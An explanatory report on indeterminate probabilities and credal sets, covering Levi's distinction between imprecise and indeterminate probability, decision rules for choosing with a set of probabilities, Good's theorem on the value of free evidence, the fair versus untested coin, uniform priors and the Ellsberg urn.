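# Indeterminate probabilities as a sign of ignorance and a reason to gather more data

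## What it means to leave a probability indeterminate

A probability is indeterminate when the evidence does not determine a single value for it. The standard view in epistemology, decision theory and statistics is that a rational agent has an exact degree of belief in every proposition it can consider, so one probability function represents its opinion. The rival view, which allows indeterminate probabilities, uses a set of probability functions instead, and the set is wide where the agent knows little.

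In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger on the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is unclear how confident an onlooker should be that the next item will be toothpaste. Two out of three suggests one number, but nobody has a theory of what such a person carries around, and many other numbers look just as defensible. General recipes for finding a neutral probability do not help much, because their answer here depends on seemingly arbitrary choices about the language used to describe the possibilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Now suppose the stranger offers a bet on the next item, which the onlooker must accept or decline.

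One question is whether the onlooker should settle on a single probability or hold a set of them. Another is whether a wide set is a reason to gather more data before betting, say by watching a few more items come out. A set could correctly represent ignorance without implying anything about whether to gather data, and an agent with a single number can have excellent reasons to look in the bag. People easily confuse the two questions because "I don't know" and "I should find out" are so closely linked in ordinary speech.

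### Credences, sets and updating

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayesian theory, the standard account, gives a rational agent one probability function, which assigns a credence to every proposition and obeys the usual laws of probability. Credences bear on choice through expected value. To find the expected value of an option *a*, multiply what the option yields in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, and add up:

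E(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *a*(*s*)

In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani considers a bet in which the agent pays £5 and gets £10 if it rains tomorrow. If the agent cares only about money and values each pound equally, a credence of *p* in rain gives the bet an expected value of 10*p* − 5 pounds. This is zero at *p* = 0.5, the break-even probability, where taking and declining the bet have equal expected value. An agent with a single credence in rain only has to check whether it is above or below 0.5.

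Mahtani's agent instead has a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent its opinion. The set's members give rain every probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and over this range the bet is worth anything from −£1 to +£3. Whatever is true under every member is true of the agent, so this agent regards rain as at least 40% likely. The members differ on whether rain is more likely than not, so there is no answer to whether the agent regards it as more likely than not. In the extreme case, the range runs from 0 to 1 and is called vacuous, which means the agent has no opinion about the proposition.

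The range summarizes the set but loses information. Here "rain" has the range 0.4 to 0.8 and "no rain" has 0.2 to 0.6. Someone who saw only these ranges might combine 0.8 for rain with 0.6 for no rain, but no member of the set assigns both, because each member's two probabilities add up to 1.

Some defenders of credal sets claim only that a rational person may have one. The philosopher James Joyce, as Mahtani reports, makes the stronger claim that a rational person must have one whenever the evidence does not justify anything more precise.

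When evidence arrives, the usual procedure is member-by-member updating: apply Bayes' rule separately to each function in the set, and let the results form the new set. Suppose a weather service forecasts rain on 90% of the days before rain and on 10% of the days before dry weather, and today it forecasts rain. For the member with rain at 0.4, the new probability is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

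and the same sum takes 0.8 to about 0.97. The range has moved up and shrunk, from 0.4–0.8 to 0.86–0.97, and the £5 bet is now worth taking under every member. Had the service forecast a dry day, the range would have become 0.07–0.31 and every member would have favoured refusing. So in this case the evidence settles the choice whichever way it comes out. The members here agree about how reliable the forecast is, which they need not do.

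### A number nobody has found, and a number that does not exist

Two agents can both report that the probability of rain is "between 0.4 and 0.8" and mean different things. The first has a definite credence, perhaps 0.63, or at least should have one, but cannot say exactly what it is. The second has examined the evidence carefully and found that it does not single out a number. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who insisted on this distinction for much of his career, calls the first agent's probability imprecise and the second agent's indeterminate in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985).

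For imprecise probability he borrows an image from the statistician I. J. Good. One probability function sits inside a black box, and the set collects the hypotheses about which function it is. Under indeterminacy the set is no list of suspects. Every function in it is one that the agent may properly use to work out expected values, and there is no further fact about which is the agent's real one. (Good may not have held the view that bears his image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes a passage in which he seems to treat exact numbers as a convenience for calculation.)

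Indeterminacy is a claim about rational belief, not about how well people can measure their credences. Levi claims that on thin evidence "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary", even for superhumans, who have no trouble with introspection or arithmetic. He therefore rejects the ideal of assigning a single number to every credence. Difficulty in measuring credences is compatible with that ideal. Everyone accepts that people read their own credences badly, and Levi remarks that one can hardly expect finer measurement here than in physics. A defender of single numbers can agree and attribute the problem to the agent's limited self-knowledge.

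Even experts have made this mistake. Levi wrote the 1985 paper against Richard Jeffrey, a leading decision theorist, who thought his own theory already produced Levi's sets. Jeffrey's sets arose because several combinations of probabilities and values can fit the same complete ranking of preferences. But an agent with a complete ranking has nothing left to be undecided about. Jeffrey later conceded that his sets had no bearing on the problems of choice Levi had in mind.

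The distinction matters a good deal in deciding whether to gather more data. An agent with an imprecise probability can narrow its range without learning anything about the weather, by reflecting harder or by answering a statistician's questions about bets. If the probability is indeterminate, there is no more precise number to uncover, so the agent needs new evidence unless it changes its mind about what the existing evidence supports. Much of the literature uses "imprecise probability" for both cases, but this report always uses "indeterminate" in Levi's sense.

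### Three rules for choosing with a set

"Maximise expected value" gives no verdict when one option is best under some members of the set and another option is best under others. Theorists have proposed a good many replacements, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six criteria. The debate about ignorance turns mostly on these:

- The worst-case rule: choose the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. Statisticians call it Γ-maximin and economists maxmin expected utility.
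- E-admissibility, Levi's rule: an option may be chosen if it is best according to at least one member of the set.
- Maximality, the rule of the statistician Peter Walley: an option may be chosen unless some other option is better according to every member.

All of these rules exclude an option when another beats it under every probability in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues observe that each rule agrees with ordinary expected value maximisation if the set has only one member. The rules give different answers in a small example from Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, which has two possible states and a probability of state 1 anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

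| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses h, because its guaranteed 0.4 is higher than 0.25, the lowest expected value of f and g. E-admissibility rules out h, because either f or g has an expected value of at least 0.5 whatever the probability of state 1. The agent may choose either of them, since f is best when state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and g is best otherwise. Maximality allows all three options. Option f beats h only under members of the set that put the probability of state 1 above 0.4, and g beats h only under members that put it below 0.6, so neither beats h under every member.

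Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that it is not reasonable to take h. If h is not the best choice under any probability function the agent regards as permissible, he argues, then the agent has already ruled it out, much as one rules out a proposition that could not be true. He also objects that maximality discards information. His example uses dollar bets, but the same point applies here. If the sure payment rises from 0.4 to 0.6, h becomes the best choice under the permissible functions that give state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so E-admissibility, which excluded h before, now allows it. Maximality gives the same verdict at both payments because it only compares options in pairs.

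Walley's side replies that the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between f and g. This mixture has an expected value of exactly 0.5 under every member, because g gains whatever f loses as the probability of state 1 falls. It therefore beats h under every member, so all three rules now reject h. More generally, E-admissibility and maximality coincide once every such mixture is available. Levi answers that mixtures are usually not available, and that if they always were, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. This is a fair theoretical point, but h still looks hard to defend for an agent that has a coin and sticks to the result. If the coin picks f and the agent then applies the worst-case rule again to f and h, it will go back to h.

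Levi's own rule also has the odd result that h is E-admissible when the only alternative is f, and when the only alternative is g, but not when both are available. An agent with a single probability could never choose this way. To rank h at least level with f, it must give state 1 a probability of 0.4 or lower, which makes g worth at least 0.6, well above the value of h. Levi accepts the pattern as a consequence of indeterminacy, since choosing h over f in one situation does not commit the agent to a particular probability that it must carry over to the next choice. That defence fails under the black-box reading, because the agent is supposed to be estimating one function and ought to stick to its estimate.

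### When the members of the set favour different options

An agent in this position has more than one kind of response open to it, and only one of them involves data.

Levi lets an agent choose among E-admissible options by a further rule, which compares their security, meaning each option's lowest expected value. Accepting and refusing the £5 bet on rain are both E-admissible, but refusing has the higher security. The rule does not decide between f and g, which tie at 0.25. Levi denies that using it amounts to pessimism about the weather, because the credal set stays unchanged and the rule expresses what the agent cares about when expected value doesn't settle the choice. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin go further and have the agent choose by this worst-case rule alone.

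The agent can also decline to commit. An agent with one number always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, because if taking the bet is worth −£1, offering it to someone else is worth +£1. With a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for rain, taking the £5 bet could be worth as little as −£1 and offering it as little as −£3, so the agent can reasonably do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a merit of credal sets, since suspending judgement ought to include being unwilling to bet either way. It also distinguishes having no preference from being indifferent, because any small bonus will sway an indifferent agent. If the prize on f rises from 1 to 1.05, an agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 in each state will now prefer f to g, while the agent with the credal set remains undecided.

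Declining to bet is still a choice, and it can cost money. Levi discusses Walley's worry about a pair of bets. One wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other has the payoffs reversed. An agent who declines each bet separately gets nothing, but taking both would have guaranteed $10. Levi replies that an agent who expects both offers should treat them as one decision, which works for offers the agent can foresee. Outside betting, there is often no neutral option, as when a doctor must either give a treatment or withhold it.

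The remaining response is to postpone the decision and learn more. None of the three rules includes an instruction to do this. Waiting for evidence is another option with its own drawbacks, and the agent has to compare it with the rest. Its benefit is the value of information, which is how much the expected value of the decision rises if the agent first learns something. In the example of the £5 bet and the weather service, the agent should refuse the bet without a forecast under the member that gives rain a probability of 0.4, for an expected value of zero. With a forecast, it can bet only when the service predicts rain, winning £5 with probability 0.36 and losing £5 with probability 0.06, for an expected £1.50. The forecast is worth £2 under the member at 0.5 and 50p under the member at 0.8. At any price below 50p, buying the forecast is therefore better than deciding without it under every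 member.

The value of the forecast depends on whether it could change the agent's choice, not on how wide the range is. An agent with a single credence of 0.5 has a range with no width, yet it would pay up to £2 for the same forecast. If the stake is cut from £5 to 50p and the prize stays at £10, the break-even probability falls to 0.05. Even after a forecast of dry weather, every member of the set gives rain a probability of at least 0.06, so the agent will bet whatever the service predicts. The forecast is then worthless to the agent, although the range is as wide as before.

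Credal sets also complicate learning from evidence. An agent that starts with the vacuous range will still have it after the forecast, because whenever one member's probability moves away from a value, another's moves onto it. Other evidence produces dilation, in which the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence is always worth having before a decision for agents with a single probability function. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that his theorem does not extend to credal sets under the plausible decision theories now available for them.

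## A fair coin and an untested coin: one number for two states of knowledge

A laboratory has measured one coin and found that its chance of landing heads is exactly 1/2. A second coin has never been tossed or examined, and it could be weighted towards either side by any amount. What credence should an agent give to heads on the next toss of each coin?

The agent's credence in heads should be 1/2 for the fair coin, because a credence should match a known chance. The usual answer for the untested coin is also 1/2. The agent has no reason to expect heads more than tails, and under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. So the agent gives the same number to a coin whose chance of heads it knows and a coin whose chance of heads it doesn't know.

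Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, illustrates this with a single coin. Max has no evidence about the coin and gives heads a credence of 0.5. A laboratory then examines it and reports a 0.5 chance of heads. Max now has excellent evidence, but his credence is still 0.5. Starting with a different number would not have avoided the problem, because if he had picked 0.3 on a whim, the laboratory might have reported a chance of 0.3. Karl Popper called a puzzle of this kind the paradox of ideal evidence.

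The two coins also call for different behaviour. Someone about to bet on the untested coin would benefit from tossing it a few times first, but testing the fair coin would be a waste of time. The credence in heads is 1/2 for both coins, so it can't explain this difference. Defenders of credal sets conclude that a single probability leaves out how much evidence there is. Their opponents reply that the agent's credences about things other than the next toss already contain that information.

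### Weight and balance

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to argue that describing a belief takes two numbers, a probability and a measure of the knowledge behind it. In his example, someone hides a bean from the bag under a thimble, and an observer guesses its colour by drawing other beans and putting them back. After drawing one white bean and one black one, the observer might call it an even chance that the hidden bean is black. After a thousand draws that split evenly, the observer would give the same answer with far more confidence. Peirce thought it made no sense to call the chance even when the observer had no knowledge at all.

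The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the missing quantity the name "weight" in 1921. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, Keynes wrote, but it always adds weight. He doubted that weight was measurable in general, and he was unsure what to do with it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, quotes him asking whether, of two equal probabilities, one should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. Keynes found the question "highly perplexing". (The phrase "weight of evidence" causes trouble of its own. In law, as Peden (2018) warns, it typically means the direction in which the evidence points.)

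James Joyce distinguishes the weight of evidence from its balance, which is how far it favours one hypothesis over another. The evidence about both coins is perfectly balanced between heads and tails, but only the evidence about the fair coin has any weight. A single credence of 1/2 represents the balance. A credal set can represent both, because the fair coin gets the single value 0.5 and the untested coin gets the vacuous range from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a measure of how far evidence about heads is lacking, which is 1 minus the lowest probability of heads and the lowest probability of tails. The result is 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the untested coin. With a single probability function it is 0 for every proposition, so an agent that has one can never represent its evidence as lacking.

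Mark Kaplan accepts that a single credence is right for an agent in an ideal evidential position, such as one who knows a coin's bias. Like Levi, he rejects it, even as an ideal, for an agent with thin evidence, who would be "not giving evidence its due" by adopting one. Scott Sturgeon goes further and holds that "evidence and attitude aptly based on it must match in character", so that fuzzy evidence justifies at best a fuzzy attitude. Gregory Wheeler criticises this matching thesis, but the case for credal sets requires only that some evidence fails to support an exact credence. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports an exact credence, and that real people may fall short of it only because their computing powers are limited. The untested coin is an awkward example for her, since having no evidence isn't complicated.

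The width of the range is a poor measure of the weight of evidence in general. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined the untested coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. There is more evidence than before, but the range may be just as wide. This is the standard counterexample to Peter Walley's tentative suggestion of measuring weight by width.

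Smith agrees that single probabilities are inadequate but rejects credal sets as the remedy. He instead uses belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. An agent has one unit of belief to distribute and may put some of it on a group of possibilities without dividing that part among the group's members. Its degree of belief in a claim is the total it has put on that claim and on anything that implies it. For the untested coin, Max puts the whole unit on "heads or tails", so his degrees of belief in heads and in tails are both 0. After the laboratory's report, he moves half to each. Smith finds it odd to represent having no evidence by an infinite collection of probability functions when a single assignment is enough. At the least, his model shows that the two coins are an argument for using more than one number to represent belief, but not for credal sets in particular.

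### The rest of the probability function

A Bayesian with a single probability function already has more than one number for each coin. The function assigns a credence to heads on the next toss, two heads in a row, six heads in ten tosses, and heads on the second toss given heads on the first. Nearly all of these credences differ between the two coins.

Let θ be the untested coin's chance of heads, and suppose the agent considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing any data. This starting opinion is called a uniform prior. It is also a second-order distribution, because it gives probabilities to the possible values of a chance. The agent's credence in heads is the average of θ, which is 1/2, the same as for the fair coin. Its credence in two heads in a row is the average of θ², which is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the fair coin. The agent will therefore accept different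 bets on the two coins when the bet is on two heads in a row.

With a uniform prior, the credence in heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is

(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A single head raises the agent's credence in heads on the next toss of the untested coin from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12. Its credence for the fair coin stays at 1/2 because it is certain of that coin's chance. An agent that began with a uniform prior and has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses also has a credence of 1/2, but one more head will raise it only to about 0.505, and ten more in a row to about 0.545.

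Brian Skyrms calls this resistance to change resilience. On his account, the weight behind a credence is reflected in how much new evidence would change it, and a single probability function already specifies this through its conditional probabilities. Popper's paradox arises only if we consider just Max's credence about the next toss, because the laboratory's report did change his other opinions. If he started with a uniform prior, his credence in two heads in a row fell from 1/3 to 1/4, and further tosses would no longer change his credence in heads.

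Kaplan would regard a uniform prior as unjustified precision, but Richard Jeffrey wrote that he would adopt it "as a precise characterization of my uncertainty", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A uniform prior assigns definite numbers, but those numbers describe an agent who has hardly any idea how the coin behaves.

An online debate about "meta-probability", meaning a probability distribution over probabilities, considered the same problem using gambling machines. A player has two $1 coins. A brown box has a 0.45 chance of returning $2 for each coin. A green box is equally likely to be a dud that never pays or a good machine that pays with probability 0.9, so its chance of paying out for the first coin is also 0.45. In either box, the first coin loses ten cents on average. The player should still treat the boxes differently, as the expected final holdings show.

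| Plan | Brown box | Green box |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both coins | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Play both coins regardless | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Play one, and the other only if the first pays | $1.86 | $2.26 |

The writer who introduced the boxes took them to show that a single probability doesn't capture everything the player knows. A critic answered that the probabilities were fine, and that the mistake was to value the first coin by its immediate payout and ignore its future consequences, which include learning which kind of machine this is. A player who works out the expected value of every plan, as in the table, gets the right answer by ordinary methods.

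The critic also offered a parody in which a disorganised employer pays $100 for each day worked since the last payday, and each day has a one in five chance of being payday. A worker who counts only today's expected payment values a day's work at $20 and never goes to work. Replacing the one in five with a distribution peaked at 0.2 doesn't help the worker. Another participant pointed out that one in five would also be the right number if a fifth of employers paid every day and the rest never did. In that case, a worker who isn't paid on Monday should not return on Tuesday.

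The critic is right that nothing here goes beyond standard probability. But the reply about employers is also right, because the probability of being paid today isn't enough to decide whether to come back tomorrow. That decision requires probabilities for whole sequences of events, and a distribution over chances is a compact way of representing them. The dispute is therefore about whether "a single probability" means one number or one function.

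### Good's theorem

Does an agent with a single probability function have any reason to want a more resilient credence? A. J. Ayer raised this question in 1957 as a problem for the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and evidence. A horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact plus much more information. The problem is to explain why someone should bet on the basis of the second probability if both are correct statements of a logical relation.

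I. J. Good answered in 1967, in a three-page note. He proved that an agent which maximises expected value never lowers the expected value of its decision by making a free observation first. Suppose the agent must choose an act *a*ⱼ, and the act is worth *u*ᵢⱼ if hypothesis *H*ᵢ is true. An agent that chooses at once gets the expected value of the best act:

V(now) = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ

Alternatively it can run an experiment, see which result *E*ₖ occurs, update by Bayes' rule, and then choose the act that is best in the light of that result:

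V(look first) = Σₖ P(*E*ₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ | *E*ₖ) *u*ᵢⱼ

For the proof, write *f*(*j*, *k*) for what act *j* contributes to expected value through result *k*:

*f*(*j*, *k*) = P(*E*ₖ) Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ | *E*ₖ) *u*ᵢⱼ

Adding up *f*(*j*, *k*) over all the results gives the ordinary expected value of act *j*. Therefore

V(now) = maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*) and V(look first) = Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*)

Let act *b* be the best choice without the experiment. For each result *k*, the largest *f*(*j*, *k*) is at least as large as *f*(*b*, *k*), because *b* is one of the acts available. Adding these inequalities over all results gives V(look first) ≥ V(now). An agent that has looked can always ignore what it saw and choose *b*, so looking first is never worse than choosing now, and it is better if some result makes another act better than *b*.

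Bradley and Steele explain the proof with a table that has a column for each result. Such a table works well for a single test toss of the untested coin, with a uniform prior. After the test toss, the agent must bet on heads or tails for the next toss, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong.

| Act | Expected value if the test toss is heads | Expected value if it is tails | Average |
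|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Without tossing, an agent has to pick from the last column, where the maximum is 0. If it tosses first, it gets the maximum of each column, and these average 1/3. Good's theorem is the general fact that the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages.

The two are equal when some act remains among the best whatever the result. (Torsell states the exception more narrowly, as the case in which the whole set of best acts is the same after every result, but one act common to all of them is enough.)

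An observation is "free" here only if it costs nothing and doesn't change the value of any outcome. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel one is reading. The information costs nothing, but it spoils the book, so the theorem doesn't apply. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restriction. Cases like the novel support his claim, but they don't count against the proof.

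The theorem also concerns the value of information as judged before the result is known. In another of Bradley and Steele's examples, a fair coin selects either an urn full of black marbles or an urn full of white ones. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so it is worth 1 on average. Learning which urn was selected before deciding whether to bet raises the expected value to 1.5, because the agent then bets only if the marble is sure to be black. If the urn turns out to hold white marbles, the agent's expectations drop from 1 to 0, but the information can still be worth having.

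Several people found the result before Good. L. J. Savage proved it in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer covered the value of sampling in a 1961 book whose influence Good acknowledged. In 1986 Skyrms found a two-page note in which Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved something equivalent. Its title, "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", suggests that he was responding to Keynes. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published on the problem in 1931. In her example, a card lying face down has a 3/13 probability of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). A closer look reveals a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Both probabilities are correct given the information they are based on. To explain why the one based on more information is preferable, she showed that someone facing a series of bets has at least as high a total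 expected gain with more information as with less.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's theorem to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light. Good also wanted his theorem to justify Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, the rule that one should use all the evidence one has. Bradley and Steele object that seeking new evidence is different from using evidence already in hand. Good had anticipated this objection and suggested treating one's existing evidence as a record, so that consulting the record is itself a free observation. *The Principle of Total Evidence* (Schurz 2024) bases a new justification of Carnap's principle on Good's proof.

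### What a test toss is worth

For the fair coin, a test toss is worth 0. The agent will be indifferent between heads and tails however the toss comes out, and so will the agent after a thousand tosses. With the untested coin the value depends on how many tosses the agent can have before it makes the even bet. Under a uniform prior:

| Test tosses | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
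| 3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.43 |
| 99 | 0.495 |
| Full knowledge of the bias | 1/2 |

With three tosses, for example, a uniform prior makes 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads equally likely. If all three tosses match, the credence that the next toss will land the same way is 4/5, so the bet is worth 0.6. If they split two to one, the credence in the side that came up twice is 3/5, so the bet is worth 0.2. The two cases are equally likely, so the bet is worth 0.4 on average.

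A second toss always changes the agent's credence, but it can't improve the agent's choice by itself. After one head, the agent will bet on heads. Another head makes it more confident in that bet, and a tail returns its credence to 1/2, where betting on heads is still as good as any other option. But the second toss can make a third one useful. If further tosses cost *c* each, the agent can buy a second toss and then buy a third only if the second is tails. This happens a third of the time, and the third toss then raises the value of the bet from 0 to 0.2. The plan therefore gains 1/15 on average and costs 4*c*/3 on average. It is worthwhile if a toss costs less than 0.05, but an agent that looked only one toss ahead would not buy the second toss.

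With a single probability function, the agent can work out that it should toss the untested coin and not the fair one, what the toss is worth, and when to stop. Credal sets may have other uses, but we don't need them to explain why ignorance can be a reason to gather data.

Keynes asked whether to prefer a probability that rests on more knowledge. To a Bayesian, an agent that must bet at once should be indifferent between the fair coin and the untested coin. If it can toss its chosen coin once for free before betting, it should prefer the untested coin, by 1/3. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin when there is no test toss, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience can't justify this preference, because the expected value of a single immediate bet depends only on the credence in heads.

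According to the EA Forum's *Value of information*, a topic page on a discussion site for effective altruists, information is usually, though not always, worth more to an agent when its credences are less resilient. Gärdenfors and Sahlin describe three tennis matches. In match A, the agent knows that the players are evenly matched. In match B, it has never heard of either player. In match C, it has heard that one player is much better, but not which one. The agent's credence that a given player wins is 1/2 in all three.

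Suppose the agent will make an even bet of 1 on one of the players, and that the better player in match C wins nine times out of ten. Learning who is better raises the expected value of that bet from 0 to 0.8. In match B, with a uniform prior over a player's chance of winning, even full knowledge of that chance would be worth only 0.5. The agent knows more about match C than about match B, yet has more to gain from asking about match C. The agent needs the whole distribution over a player's chance of winning to work out what more evidence is worth.

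### What justifies the uniform prior?

The figure of 1/3 for a test toss depends on the uniform prior, and an agent that knows nothing about the coin needs a reason to adopt that prior. The principle of indifference seems to support it, since it treats every possible bias equally. But the same principle could just as well apply to sequences of tosses, giving heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails a probability of 1/4 each, and so on for longer sequences. An agent that starts this way behaves as though it knew the coin to be fair. Its credence in heads would stay at 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row, so it would pay nothing for a test toss. Peirce noticed this and thought it ruined the principle. He argued that if every arrangement of things is equally probable, past experience is worthless as a guide to the future.

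Symmetry doesn't decide the matter. Suppose the agent treats heads and tails alike, so that θ averages 1/2, and let *v* be the variance of θ, a measure of how widely the prior spreads it. After a head on the test toss, the credence in another head is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ:

(1/4 + *v*) / (1/2) = 1/2 + 2*v*

An even bet on heads is then worth 4*v*. By symmetry the same goes for tails, so one test toss is worth four times the variance. Here are some priors that all give heads a credence of 1/2:

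| Prior over the coin's chance of heads | Value of one toss | Value of full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 or 0.6, equally likely | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 1 | 1 |

So an agent deciding whether to pay 0.2 for a toss will buy under the last two priors and refuse under the others. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no reason to favour any row of this table. Joyce complains that exact credences commit a believer to very definite opinions even when the evidence falls far short of supporting them. The uniform prior, for example, makes 0 heads in 100 tosses exactly as likely as 50 heads, which is a strong claim for someone who says they know nothing about the coin.

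A credal set containing all these priors doesn't solve the agent's practical problem, because the value of a toss ranges from 0 to 1 across the priors. But it avoids implying that the evidence singles out 1/3. The disagreement hardly matters when the price is low enough. If a toss costs 0.01, it is worth buying under every prior in the table except the one that gives probability 1 to the coin being fair.

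Jake Chandler generalises the objection with two requirements for suspending judgement about an unknown quantity *X*. The agent should treat intervals of equal length alike, which for a single probability function means having a uniform prior over *X*. The agent should also suspend judgement about any other quantity that describes essentially the same thing, such as 1/*X*. No single probability function can meet both requirements.

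The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real pair of such quantities from climate science, how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ice takes between 1 and 4 hours to fall through the cloud. A uniform prior over the time gives a probability of 1/3 that it takes less than 2 hours. The ice therefore falls through between 1/4 and 1 of the cloud's depth per hour, and it takes less than 2 hours if the rate is above 1/2. A uniform prior over the rate gives a probability of 2/3 that this happens. The set of all probability functions meets both of Chandler's requirements, since it favours no interval on either scale.

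The agent can treat the coin's two sides alike. In Elga's example, a stranger has pulled toothpaste, a jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, and the agent has no comparable set of outcomes to treat alike. The formula for the coin extends naturally to objects of *K* kinds. If every possible mix of the kinds is equally likely in advance, then after two tubes of toothpaste in three draws, the credence that the next object is toothpaste is (2 + 1)/(3 + *K*). This is 3/5 for an onlooker who divides the world into toothpaste and everything else, 1/2 for one who adds jellyfish as a third kind, and 3/13 for one who starts with ten kinds, including toothpaste.

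These onlookers also disagree about whether to keep watching. Suppose each can accept or decline an even bet of 1 on toothpaste, now or after seeing one more object. The onlooker with two kinds will accept now, and no next object would make declining better. The onlooker with ten kinds will decline even if the next object is toothpaste, because that would raise the credence only to 2/7. Another look is therefore worth 0 to both. The onlooker with three kinds is indifferent between accepting and declining now, and would pay up to 1/14 for another look.

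Jon Williamson, who defends neutral priors, replies that an agent's choice of language already encodes some of its evidence, so someone who sorts objects into ten kinds knows something that someone with two kinds doesn't. That is plausible for a botanist classifying plants, whose categories come from long experience, but less plausible for a passer-by considering a bag. One can also follow William James and hold that people may believe what they like as long as it fits the evidence, so each onlooker is entitled to a number and to the view about sampling that goes with it. This keeps the single probability function, but anyone who takes this view must admit that, for the bag, the decision to look further came from the onlooker's choice of prior and not from the evidence.

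## Bets on an urn of unknown mix: choosing without a single probability

An agent often has to choose before it can collect more data. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described such a choice, in which many people seem to act without a single probability function. Of the 90 marbles in an urn, 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and the agent chooses first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV. All four bets pay the same prize.

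| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Ellsberg predicted that most people would prefer I to II and IV to III, each time choosing the bet whose chance of winning they know. This is another case of ambiguity aversion, where "ambiguity" means uncertainty with unknown probabilities.

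No single probability function fits both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the agent's credences in red, blue and yellow. An agent that maximises expected value and prefers I to II must have *r* > *b*. If it also prefers IV to III, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which is a contradiction. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because each bet pays either the prize or nothing, so the agent should take the bet that is more likely to win, however much it values the prize.

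The worst-case rule produces Ellsberg's pattern of choosing I and IV. The credal set gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for I against 0 for II, and 2/3 for IV against 1/3 for III. E-admissibility allows either bet in each pair, and Levi's further security rule then selects I and IV. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katie Steele with observing that this works only if the probability is indeterminate in Levi's sense. If one function in the set were the agent's real one, it would have to make both choices best, and no function in the set does.

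The pattern also depends on treating the two choices separately. Suppose the agent makes both, and a fair coin then decides which of its two bets counts. An agent with the ambiguous bets II and III wins with probability *b*/2 + (*r* + *y*)/2, which is 1/2 whatever the urn contains. Choosing I and IV also gives 1/2. The ambiguity of II cancels that of III, so an agent that considers the choices together has no reason to avoid II and III, even under the worst-case rule.

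### How often people choose this way

A preference for I over II proves little by itself, because someone may think that blue is rarer than red, so experimenters have to ask about both pairs. *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* (Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, 2016) cites a count in which ambiguity-averse responses averaged 27% across seven studies of Ellsberg's single urn and 66% across ten studies of a simpler design, in which subjects choose between an urn with equal numbers of two colours and an urn with an unknown mix.

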